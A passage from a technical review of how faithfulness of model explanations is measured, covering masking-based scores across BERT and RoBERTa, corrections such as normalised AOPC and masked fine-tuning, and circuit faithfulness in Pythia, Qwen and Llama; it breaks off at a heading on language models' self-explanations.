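Faithfulness scores can differ for more reasons between model families than between retrained copies of one classifier, because the families may use different architectures and tokenizers. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) compared BERT with RoBERTa, which has the same basic architecture but a different tokenizer and much more pretraining data.

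### A large gap at equal accuracy

Crothers and colleagues used public classifiers for film reviews (SST-2), tweets about climate change and two collections of online comments, which the models label as toxic or not. They ranked the tokens by integrated gradients and replaced them with the "unknown" token, most important first, until the predicted class changed. Their score is

fidelity = 1 − average flip fraction

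so higher is better. A text whose class never changes counts as a flip fraction of 1, whereas Serrano and Smith left such inputs out. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Dataset | Macro F1, BERT | Macro F1, RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT | Fidelity, RoBERTa | Texts that never change class, BERT | Texts that never change class, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 35.0 | 35.5 |
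| Wikipedia comments | 90.3 | 90.7 | 30.4 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 86.0 |
| Civil Comments | 83.6 | 83.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 |
| Climate tweets | 65.0 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 5.5 | 14.0 |

On Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa are almost equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity is more than two and a half times RoBERTa's. Each fidelity score comes from about 200 texts. The gap on SST-2 is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance, but the gap on Wikipedia comments is far too large to be chance.

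Crothers and colleagues trace the gap mainly to texts that never change class. In an excerpt from a positive film review, masking the three most important words lowered the positive probability from 99 to 72 per cent. Masking two more words raised it to 95 per cent, so this text gets the worst possible flip fraction even though the explanation had identified the right words. The problem is worse with the Wikipedia toxicity data, where about 91 per cent of comments are inoffensive and deleting words from an inoffensive comment hardly ever makes it toxic. The metric therefore penalises a model for sensibly keeping its prediction.

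The figure of 9.0 per cent for BERT on Wikipedia comments needs checking. If n is the share of texts that never change class, the average flip fraction among the remaining texts is 1 − fidelity/(1 − n). This is between 0.14 and 0.30 for seven of the eight models but 0.67 for BERT on Wikipedia comments. The 9.0 may be a misprint, since a value of around 60 would put this model in the same range as the others. It could also be right, because about 9 per cent of the comments are toxic. If this BERT model classifies heavily masked text as toxic, the toxic comments will be the only ones that never change class. In that case the gap between the two models mostly reflects how each classifies a string of "unknown" tokens.

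The same formula corrects a claim by Crothers and colleagues, who take RoBERTa's fidelity of 11.8 to mean that, on average, 88.2 per cent of a comment's tokens must be removed before its class changes. That average includes the 86 per cent of comments whose class never changed. The rest changed class after an average of only 16 per cent of their tokens had been removed.

To show that masked texts are unlike the training data, Crothers and colleagues averaged the outputs of each network's second-to-last layer over a text and compared these averages before and after masking. The more tokens they masked, the further the averages moved from those of ordinary texts. In film reviews, which averaged 12 tokens, masking two was enough to separate the masked texts visibly from the originals. RoBERTa's averages moved less than BERT's on Wikipedia comments, which may be why its predictions changed so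 rarely. The experiment did not test whether the unfamiliar inputs caused the predictions to change.

Crothers and colleagues' best evidence against ranking the two families comes from 32 further models. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on ordinary texts mixed with texts that one of four adversarial attacks had altered slightly to fool a classifier. On ordinary Civil Comments texts, BERT's fidelity rose from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on the attack, and RoBERTa's rose from 5.0 to between 60.3 and 86.9. RoBERTa now scored higher than BERT for all four attacks. On SST-2, the same training hardly changed either model's fidelity. Because training can reverse the difference between BERT and RoBERTa, it is not a property of the family. Crothers and colleagues recommend using masking scores to compare explanations of one model, not to compare models.

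### Scoring each model against its own limits

Edin and colleagues agree that raw scores are not comparable but think a correction can make them so. The best attainable AOPC varied between their toy models, and they looked for the same variation in twelve public language models based on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT or GPT-2. On very short Yelp reviews, the highest attainable AOPC was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model fine-tuned on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model and poor for the second. Their remedy is to rescale:

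normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) ÷ (upper limit − lower limit)

(One equation in the paper subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would make every score zero or negative. The algorithm subtracts the lower limit, as here.)

The exact version of the method finds the limits for each input as in the toy models, by trying every order of removal, which means N! orders for N features. That is more work than necessary, because a masked input depends only on which features are missing and not on the order in which they went. For 12 features, a researcher could find the limits from 4,096 masked inputs instead of 479 million orders. Even so, the number doubles with each extra feature, so longer texts need an approximation. Edin and colleagues use beam search, which keeps only the B most promising partial orders:

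1. Record the model's output for the full input, and start with one empty order whose total is 0.
2. Extend each order by every feature it does not yet contain, one at a time.
3. For each extended order, mask all of its features and add the fall in output to its total.
4. Keep the B orders with the highest totals and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the orders contain all N features, then divide the highest total by N to get the upper limit.
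6. Run the search again, keeping the lowest totals instead, to get the lower limit.
7. Compute the AOPC for the explanation's own order and rescale it with the formula.

The beam size B matters when features are redundant. Suppose a model's output is 0.6(x₁ ∨ x₂) + 0.2x₃ + 0.2x₄, with all four features present. The best order removes x₁ and x₂ first and has an AOPC of 0.6. Removing x₁ or x₂ alone changes nothing, so a search with B = 1 removes x₃ and x₄ first and finds an upper limit of only 0.5. It correctly finds the lower limit of 0.4. A perfect explanation would then get a normalised score of 2, when the maximum should be 1. With B = 3 the search can find the correct upper limit.

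For most of Edin and colleagues' datasets, a beam size of 5 was enough, and an input with a hundred features took about a minute on one high-end processor. Models fine-tuned on AG-News, a collection of short news items, needed a beam size of 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect this is because some features have an effect only when several are removed together.

They then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the rankings before and after normalising. This correlation is the share of pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap.

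| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Explanation methods, comprehensiveness | Explanation methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalising usually reordered the models more than the explanation methods, except for sufficiency on SNLI. A correlation of 0.47 means that about a quarter of model pairs swapped places. The two lowest rows for models are less reliable because each dataset had only three models, so one swap lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

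The stable order of the explanation methods follows almost directly from the formula. For one model and one input, all methods have the same limits, so rescaling cannot change their order. The order can change only when researchers average over inputs with different limits.

Edin and colleagues list eleven studies that compared unnormalised AOPC across models. Some proposed self-explaining models or training methods meant to make models easier to explain, and others tested explanations on unfamiliar data. The list includes the study by Hase and colleagues, in which comprehensiveness fell after Counterfactual Training. Edin and colleagues did not recompute any of these results, so the studies' conclusions lack support but may still be right. On the three sentiment datasets, normalisation mostly preserved model rankings by comprehensiveness, so conclusions based on sufficiency are more likely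 to be wrong.

Scores still differed between model families after normalising. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best explanation method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model fine-tuned on IMDB and 0.44 for the corresponding RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's computation may fit the assumptions of current methods less well, for example that features contribute independently. But the limits used for normalising come from the model's outputs on masked text. The search for the largest possible fall in output may select a masking order that produces a large fall because the model reacts strangely to mask tokens, and an explanation that doesn't reflect those reactions would then score poorly. Normalising therefore corrects for how a model distributes and combines its reliance on features, but not for the effects of off-distribution inputs.

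### Dividing by a random baseline

A correction that needs less computation is to divide a score by the score of a random ordering on the same model. Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, did this for five explanation methods on fifteen tasks in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. They first divided each drop in probability by the drop caused by blanking the whole input, and reversed sufficiency so that higher is better. A final score of 1 means the explanation is no better than a random ordering.

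Whether multilingual models have more faithful explanations than monolingual ones depends on the model family. In French, comprehensiveness was 1.51 for a French RoBERTa and 1.06 for XLM-R, its multilingual counterpart, though XLM-R was slightly more accurate. In the BERT family, multilingual BERT scored higher, at 1.26 compared with 1.06 for the French model. The pattern was similar in the other languages, with one exception in Hindi.

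Zhao and Aletras offer two reasons, size and tokenization. The size argument is weak for the basic version of XLM-R. It has 153 million more parameters than the English RoBERTa, but the whole difference comes from its vocabulary, which has about 200,000 more entries of 768 numbers each. Multilingual BERT is also larger than the single-language BERT models, yet it mostly scored better. An XLM-R with twice as many layers did fall further behind on sufficiency, but not noticeably on comprehensiveness.

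The evidence for tokenization is better. XLM-R's tokenizer splits 26.1 per cent of English words into pieces, against 7.6 per cent for RoBERTa's. When Zhao and Aletras gave XLM-R the tokenizer of the French RoBERTa, its average comprehensiveness on the French tasks rose from 1.06 to 1.37, about two thirds of the way to the French model's 1.51. The new tokenizer also needed new token embeddings, so word splitting may not be the only cause. Splitting may lower comprehensiveness because a model can still recognise a word when only one of its pieces is missing, so removing the most important token affects the prediction less.

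The gaps between multilingual models and their counterparts shrank to at most 0.05 on "soft" versions of the metrics. These versions weaken each token in proportion to its importance instead of removing tokens. The small gaps are weak evidence that scores are comparable across models, because the soft scores were all between 0.98 and 1.22. The explanations were hardly better than random, which left the scores little room to differ.

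A random baseline doesn't remove the effect of a model's structure either. For the best possible orderings of the four toy models f₁ to f₄, dividing comprehensiveness by its random average gives 1.20, 1.44, 1.44 and 1.11, while normalised AOPC gives 1 for each. The baseline is useful for checking whether an explanation beats chance on a given model, but the margin still depends on the model, which neither correction alters.

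### Removing less of the input

Another way to avoid strange inputs is to remove less. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) does this for graph networks. Its robust score deletes each edge in the explanation with a probability of 0.1, whereas the ordinary score deletes them all, and averages the fall in the probability of the correct class over 50 repeats.

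They tested both scores on two kinds of graph network, GCN and GIN, using datasets in which a known pattern of edges determines the label. They made explanations of varying quality by deleting some edges from the true pattern and adding others. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and an explanation's distance from the true pattern. The correlation should be −1, because the score should fall as the distance grows.

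| Dataset | GCN, ordinary | GCN, robust | GIN, ordinary | GIN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG (molecules) | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The robust score is a clear improvement in almost every case, but for GIN on Tree-Grid both scores rank the explanations exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalises poorly on this task. If so, GIN may not use the true pattern, as with the house-shaped patterns of Wang and colleagues, and a low score for that pattern could be correct.

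This remedy leaves the model unchanged but measures something narrower. If a network recognises a pattern from any half of the pattern's edges, deleting a tenth of them will have almost no effect, and the score will be low even for the right explanation. The experiment also compared explanations of the same network, so it did not show that a robust score of, say, 0.2 means the same for GCN as for GIN.

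### Making missing features familiar

In a second paper from the same group, *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs from which they have randomly removed up to a fixed share β of the features. They then score explanations on this copy by removing a random selection of the features an explanation marks as important, never more than β of the whole input, so the copy has been trained on inputs with as much missing as in the test. Because the fine-tuning masks are random, they carry no information about the labels, and every explanation method can use the same copy.

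The F-Fidelity paper tested its metric by adding increasing amounts of noise to the heatmaps of an established method and checking whether the score fell. For Grad-CAM heatmaps of CIFAR-100 images, the rank correlation between noise and the score for removing important features should have been −1. It was +0.81 for ordinary removal, so noisier heatmaps mostly got better scores, and −0.60 for F-Fidelity. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, F-Fidelity reached −1.00, but ordinary removal was nearly as good at −0.97. The test assumes that the original heatmaps are faithful, since adding noise to a useless heatmap does not make it worse.

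The score now measures faithfulness to the fine-tuned copy. If the copy learns to rely on more features to handle masked inputs, the score is weak evidence about the original model. Used across families, the method would at least compare copies fine-tuned on the same kind of masks, but Zheng and colleagues did not test whether this makes the models comparable.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid the discrepancy by fine-tuning the deployed model itself to handle masked tokens. They leave half of the examples in each batch unmasked and mask a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half. They fine-tuned RoBERTa this way on 16 datasets with five seeds each. Performance on unmasked text did not drop, although training took roughly twice as many epochs and sometimes failed to converge on two artificial tasks.

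When every token is masked, a sensible classifier should predict the most common class. Ordinary fine-tuned models performed worse than this baseline, while models trained with masks matched it. Training with masks would help with the Wikipedia comments, because BERT and RoBERTa would both learn to label an empty text as inoffensive, so opposite defaults could no longer cause the gap between them. Madsen and colleagues also ran a statistical test of whether a network's internal activity on masked texts resembles its activity on randomly masked validation texts. The masked texts consistently passed only for models trained with masks.

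Their faithfulness score is the area between two performance curves, one for masking tokens at random and one for masking them by importance. They recompute importance after each round of masking, so that a token that becomes more important once another is masked can move up the ranking. They then divide the area by that of an ideal explanation, which would immediately reduce performance to its level on fully masked text. On SST-2, some methods scored 171 and 187 per cent of this ideal. These methods distinguish words that support the prediction from words that oppose it, so masking can push the model into the opposite class and lower its performance below the level on fully masked text.

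Applying masked fine-tuning to an existing model produces a different model. Madsen and colleagues did not compare faithfulness with and without this fine-tuning, because they consider the score invalid for ordinary models. It therefore remains unclear how much the fine-tuning changes what the model relies on.

Guide Labs, a developer of interpretable models, has since trained a language model from the start to fill in masked tokens, with anything from none to all of the text masked. Masks are therefore ordinary inputs for this model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Its average on standard benchmarks is within about 10 per cent of open models of similar size whose developers used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Training with masks makes Steerling-8B's removal scores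 easier to interpret, but comparing it with an ordinary language model would be no fairer than before, since the other model has not had the same training.

### Retraining after removal

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a more drastic remedy, ROAR. It removes the features that an explanation ranks as most important from every training and test image, trains a new network on what is left and measures its accuracy. A larger loss of accuracy counts as evidence for the explanation. By this test, several popular methods looked no better than ranking features at random.

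Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, think these poor results come from the test. A feature can have a negative attribution when it is stronger evidence for another class. For example, fur in a photograph of a cat may have a negative attribution because the network treats it mainly as evidence for a dog. ROAR removes features with positive attributions first, so the fur disappears from the dog photographs and stays in the cat photographs. The new network can then recognise cats by their fur, and its accuracy stays high even though the explanation was right.

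Their alternative keeps the most important features and removes the rest, so higher accuracy indicates a better explanation. In the version that needs the least computation, they retrain only the final classification layer on a tenth of the training images and freeze the rest of the network. They estimate that this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also stays closer to the original network, whose frozen layers still determine what information is extracted from the image.

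Cai and colleagues applied integrated gradients to two ImageNet models, ResNet50 and SwinT, which has a transformer architecture like that of language models. The method worked well on ResNet50 but did no better than random on SwinT. They suggest that effects may cancel along the path from the baseline to the input. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), integrated gradients gives both features an attribution of zero, because x₁ equals x₂ all along the path. But removing either feature alone changes the output from 0 to 1. Adding noise to the points on the path restored the method's performance on SwinT, which fits this account.

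This result is more informative about model families than a difference in raw scores, because each architecture has its own random baseline and the method fails to beat one of them. But the case for the new test is partly circular. On small datasets, Cai and colleagues judged the test by whether it ranked integrated gradients first, as they expected from theory. When it did not do so on SwinT, they accepted the result as a discovery about the method.

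Full retraining changes what is measured more than any other remedy does. A new network can learn from features that the original ignored, so its accuracy reflects how much information remains in the data. That may be useful for comparing datasets or explanation methods, but it cannot establish how faithful an explanation is to the deployed model.

### Routing networks and tabular data

Similar difficulties appear outside text and images. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) compares neural networks that plan delivery routes one customer at a time. It combines three encoders, which represent the problem, with two decoders, which choose the next stop. One decoder can choose only stops that satisfy every constraint, such as vehicle capacity and delivery times. The other may break constraints during training but is penalized for it.

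With the strict decoder, the three encoders were close in quality, producing routes that were on average 1.4 to 1.8 per cent more expensive than the best known, but their attributions differed more. Plain gradients assigned about 60 per cent of the importance to capacity and demand for the standard attention encoder, but most of it to geography for the two graph encoders. The results also depended on the attribution method, as integrated gradients assigned the attention encoder's largest share to time windows instead. All three methods showed the flexible decoder relying more on the current state of the route.

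Afifi measures faithfulness by disturbing the most important customers and counting how often the next stop changes. The problem with the Wikipedia comments recurs here. About 75 per cent of the steps had a permissible alternative with the strict decoder, against 81 to 86 per cent with the flexible one. At the remaining steps the choice cannot change, however good the explanation is, unless the disturbance itself makes another stop permissible. A fair comparison of the decoders would count only the steps at which both had a choice. As a control, Afifi repeats the test on networks with random parameters, much as Zafar and colleagues recommend.

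Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, compared three kinds of model on 253 records about food security in Madagascar. A random forest, an XGBoost model and a neural network each predicted the severity of malnutrition from 83 features, with a test AUC above 0.99. The researchers replaced the features that SHAP or LIME ranked highest with their average values and computed

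fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top features)| ÷ |f(x)|

The table shows the result after replacing the top 3 features and the top 82.

| | Top 3, SHAP | Top 82, SHAP | Top 3, LIME | Top 82, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.858 | 0.757 | 0.875 | 0.757 |
| XGBoost | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.622 | 0.620 |
| Neural network | 0.839 | 0.735 | 0.984 | 0.734 |

Ralinirina and colleagues treat a high value as a sign of a faithful explanation and conclude that the flat 0.620 for XGBoost is uninformative because the model is overconfident. Their formula implies the opposite, because a value near 1 means that replacing the features changed almost nothing. Replacing LIME's top three features for the neural network changed its output by only 1.6 per cent, so either LIME missed the important features or the network relied on many features at once. For XGBoost, replacing three features changed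 the output by 38 per cent and replacing the other 79 added nothing, as one would expect if the model relied on very few features and both methods had found them.

The audit covered only 30 test records, so the exact values are uncertain. The error in direction is more serious, because the researchers average this fidelity with a robustness measure to get a "Trust Score" for each model and explanation method. An explanation can therefore get a higher Trust Score for highlighting features that the model barely uses.

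## Circuits inside language models across training and scale

Researchers can also remove parts of the network instead of parts of its input. A language model contains attention heads, which move information between words, and MLPs, which process the information at each word. Each component takes the outputs of earlier ones as input, so the model forms a graph of connected components. A circuit is a small part of this graph that researchers believe carries out a particular task. Its faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains when researchers disable the rest of the graph. This measure resembles sufficiency, except that higher scores are better.

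### Finding and scoring a circuit

The most studied task is indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure its performance by the logit difference, its raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". To disable an edge, they usually replace the signal it carries with the signal from a corrupted prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink.

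Disabling edges one at a time takes too long in a large model, so most studies estimate each edge's importance with EAP-IG, which applies integrated gradients to edges. The method moves from the corrupted prompt to the original in small steps and averages the gradient of performance with respect to the edge's signal. It then multiplies this average by the total change in the signal. The edges with the largest estimates in absolute value form the circuit.

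Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define the score as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, G the full model, C the circuit with everything else disabled, and ∅ the model with every edge disabled. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.0, the circuit 2.0 and the fully disabled model −2.0. Faithfulness is then (2.0 + 2.0) ÷ (3.0 + 2.0) = 0.80. It can exceed 1, because some components outside the circuit may work against the right answer, and it is negative if the circuit does worse than the fully disabled model. Some studies simply divide m(C) by m(G), which would give this circuit 0.67.

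Doubling all the logits leaves this score unchanged, so the growing confidence that distorts comprehensiveness late in training does not affect it. Confidence can affect the score when researchers measure performance as a difference in probabilities, as they do for some tasks.

### The Pythia checkpoints

The fullest early record of circuits during training comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 published checkpoints per model, covering 300 billion tokens of training. They looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on four tasks:

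- IOI, with 70 prompts.
- Gendered pronouns, with 70 prompts. After a sentence about Paul, the model should prefer "he" to "she".
- Greater-than, with 200 prompts. The model should complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.
- Subject-verb agreement, with 200 prompts. After "The keys on the cabinet", the model should prefer "are" to "is".

At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance with no more than 5 per cent of its edges.

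The models learned these tasks early. The heads that copy the correct name in IOI appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, with most of the run still to come. In Pythia-160M, performance then stayed stable while the components behind it changed. One head began copying the correct name after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. The main head that supports greater-than does so by raising the probability of the next item in a sequence. Near the end of training, it lost that function just as another head took it over.

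Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the IOI algorithm had changed along with the heads. In the final Pythia-160M model, some heads detect the repeated name, others signal that it should be avoided, and a last group copies the other name or suppresses the repeated one. For each step, the researchers disabled the heads responsible and divided the effect by that of disabling every component that could have influenced the step. The resulting shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. They stayed stable once the circuit had formed, in every model from 160 million parameters up.

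This is good evidence that the algorithm persisted, but only for IOI, a simple task that may allow few alternative algorithms. With a share of 50 per cent, other components could also contribute in ways the test would not detect.

The circuits as a whole were less stable. Circuits in larger models kept more of the same components between checkpoints, but the gendered-pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. Circuit size was stable in some cases and fluctuated widely in others, with no clear pattern by model or task.

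### Fixed faithfulness or fixed size

A study that fixes faithfulness at 80 per cent cannot show much change in faithfulness. Any variation appears instead in the circuit's size and in which components it includes. The scores below are invented examples for the best circuits of three sizes at two checkpoints.

| Edges in the circuit | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
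| 200 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

With a faithfulness threshold of 0.80, both checkpoints have equally faithful circuits, but checkpoint B's is twice as large. With a fixed size of 200 edges, faithfulness falls from 0.80 to 0.65 at checkpoint B. The fluctuating circuit sizes in Pythia may therefore be the same kind of instability that would appear as a changing score in other studies.

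Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, fixed the circuit size instead, taking the top 5 per cent of edges at each checkpoint as they fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematical problem. Accuracy rose substantially, and the circuits' edges changed two to three times as fast as their nodes. Faithfulness nevertheless stayed above 80 per cent, except on addition and subtraction before fine-tuning, where it was 77.5 per cent. Including so many edges probably helped keep the score steady, since earlier work on simpler tasks had exceeded 85 per cent with only 1 to 2 per cent of edges.

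A newer study of training, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), found a separate circuit for each prompt. It measured the share of each circuit that belonged to a common core, the components that appear in at least half of the prompts' circuits, rather than faithfulness at a fixed circuit size or circuit size at a fixed faithfulness. In OLMo-2-1B, another open model, this share was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and declined over the rest of training. But the model's accuracy was close to chance for most of that time, so the decline is little evidence about a plateau on a task the model has learned.

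### One circuit, many scores

The 80 per cent threshold also depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then rescored the best-known IOI circuit, which Kevin Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 and scored at 87 per cent.

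Disabling edges instead of whole components raised the faithfulness score substantially. Replacing signals with those from another prompt, instead of an average over many prompts, generally lowered it. So did disabling components at every word position instead of only the positions outside the circuit. Depending on the combination of these choices, scores ranged from below 0 to above 100 per cent.

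A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging over prompts comes before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25 ÷ 2.5, or 90 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 112.5 per cent. The IOI circuit's score also rose considerably when Miller and colleagues switched to the second method.

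They argue that the best circuit for a task is undefined until someone specifies how to disable the rest of the model. In their example, a tiny transformer built from a known program, one edge carries only the positions of the words. Replacing its signal with zeros destroys that information, so the edge must belong to the circuit. Replacing it with the signal from another prompt leaves the positions unchanged, so the edge can be left out. Tigges and colleagues used one procedure at every checkpoint, so their checkpoints can be compared with one another, but another procedure could have given different circuits and sizes.

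Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied enormously between individual prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute most of these extremes to the score's denominator, m(G) − m(∅). When the full model barely distinguishes the original prompt from the corrupted one, the denominator is close to zero, so a small absolute error becomes a huge relative one. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, the prompts with the worst scores tended to have small denominators and also smaller absolute gaps between circuit and model.

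This explains the extreme prompts convincingly, but it doesn't address the objection about procedures. It also implies that faithfulness scores are unreliable early in training, when the model has barely learned the task and the score's denominator is small for most prompts.

### New samples, new circuits

Changes in a circuit between checkpoints are hard to interpret without knowing how much the circuit changes when researchers repeat the search on one model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated the search 100 times on resampled prompts. Over three tasks and three models, the average overlap between two circuits (shared edges as a proportion of all edges in either) was only 0.56, and circuits were less stable in Llama-3.2-1B than in the smaller GPT-2 Small. Tigges and colleagues report no such baseline, so some of the change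 they saw in Pythia's circuits may come from the search rather than training.

Circuits can also differ when their scores are similar. Méloux and colleagues compared several settings of the circuit search for the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model. One setting gave a circuit of 28 edges that disagreed with the full model's prediction on 19 per cent of prompts, and another gave a circuit of 10 edges that disagreed on 20 per cent. The overlap between the two circuits was 0.086, which corresponds to three shared edges. This figure somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the overlap would be only about 0.36 even if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger one.

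Better estimates of importance reduce the problem. EAP-IG weights all its steps equally, even when most of the change in an edge's signal occurs in one step. Suppose the signal rises from 0 to 0.1 in the first step, where the gradient is 3, and from 0.1 to 1 in the second, where the gradient is 1. EAP-IG gives 1 × (3 + 1)/2 = 2.0. CEAP, a method from Wu and colleagues, weights each gradient by the change in signal during its step. This gives 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.2, which is closer to the edge's actual contribution along the path. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on four separate samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

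Some circuits are stable across repeated searches. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how models represent the difference between living and non-living things. Three searches with different seeds and prompts found circuits with overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 and the same faithfulness at the same circuit size. Three runs are a small sample, but they suggest that repeated searches can produce high overlap.

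However, high overlap may have an uninteresting cause. Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks in five models, treating each attention head or MLP as a unit. For circuits found with EAP-IG, disabling one task's circuit reduced accuracy on a second task almost as much as disabling the second task's own circuit. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs, which probably do general work that every task needs. If such a circuit persisted throughout training, that would not show that the model still solves a particular task in the same way.

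### Deciding whether a difference is real

Rai and colleagues estimated how much a faithfulness score varies with the choice of test prompts, and used the result to decide which differences to take seriously. They wanted to know whether a circuit found on one version of a task, such as IOI with two people, still works on another, such as IOI with three. For each version they computed a noise floor:

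1. Draw 200 prompts at random from the 200 test prompts, allowing repeats, and score the circuit on them.
2. Draw another 200 in the same way, score the same circuit again, and record the absolute difference between the two scores.
3. Repeat both steps until there are 2,000 differences.
4. Take the 95th percentile of these differences as the noise floor.

The median floor was 5.6 percentage points, but floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9. One version had a floor of about 122 points because its denominator was almost zero, and Rai and colleagues excluded the comparison that involved it.

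A circuit failed to transfer to another version if it scored below that version's own circuit by more than the larger of the two floors. For example, if the floors were 4 and 6 points and the version's own circuit scored 0.85, a transferred circuit scoring 0.81 would not count as a failure, but one scoring 0.75 would. Across 136 pairs of versions, circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in one direction in 86 and in neither direction in 7. This amounts to 100 failures in 272 tests. If the floors describe the noise correctly, chance alone would produce about seven.

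The floor may be too high or too low for comparing checkpoints. It could be too high because both circuits are scored on the same test prompts, so part of the noise cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. It could also be too low because the circuits stay fixed during resampling, which leaves out the variation that Méloux and colleagues found when they repeated the search.

The method roughly indicates the uncertainty in the Pythia results. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so a floor of 5.6 points with 200 prompts corresponds to about 9.5 points with the 70 that Tigges and colleagues used for IOI. A circuit that just reaches the 80 per cent threshold on one sample could easily miss it on another, which may explain some of the fluctuation in circuit size.

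A difference smaller than the floor doesn't show that the mechanism is the same, either. When Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box, it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuits found on each task alone scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own task, but only −0.17 and 0.12 on the other. About 70 per cent of the combined circuit's edges appeared in just one of the two separate circuits. A circuit can therefore score high while combining two mechanisms, and a score could stay steady during training while the model shifts from one mechanism to the other.

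### Different model families

Tigges and colleagues studied only Pythia, so their findings about scale may not extend to other model families. Rai and colleagues scored circuits made up of the top 5 per cent of edges in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ranked the edges with EAP-IG and with EAP, a simpler method that uses a single gradient.

| Task | Qwen, EAP-IG | Llama, EAP-IG | Qwen, EAP | Llama, EAP |
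|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in boxes | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| IOI | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

On the box task, Qwen's circuit is more faithful than Llama's with EAP-IG but less faithful with EAP. With EAP-IG, the order of the two models also depends on the task. GPT-2 Small reached only 0.63 on IOI, but 5 per cent of its edges is about 1,600, compared with roughly 50,000 in Llama. The models also differ in ability: Qwen answered 68 per cent of the box questions correctly and Llama 96 per cent. These scores measure how well a particular search worked on a particular model and task, so they cannot be used to rank the families in general by how faithfully circuits explain them.

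## Language models' own explanations across training stages and model families

A language model can explain its answer in words, either by adding a short justification or by writing a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning before the answer. These self-explanations don't assign importance values to features, so researchers cannot test them by removing the top-ranked features and measuring the effect, and use other tests instead.

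### Three tests of a self-explanation

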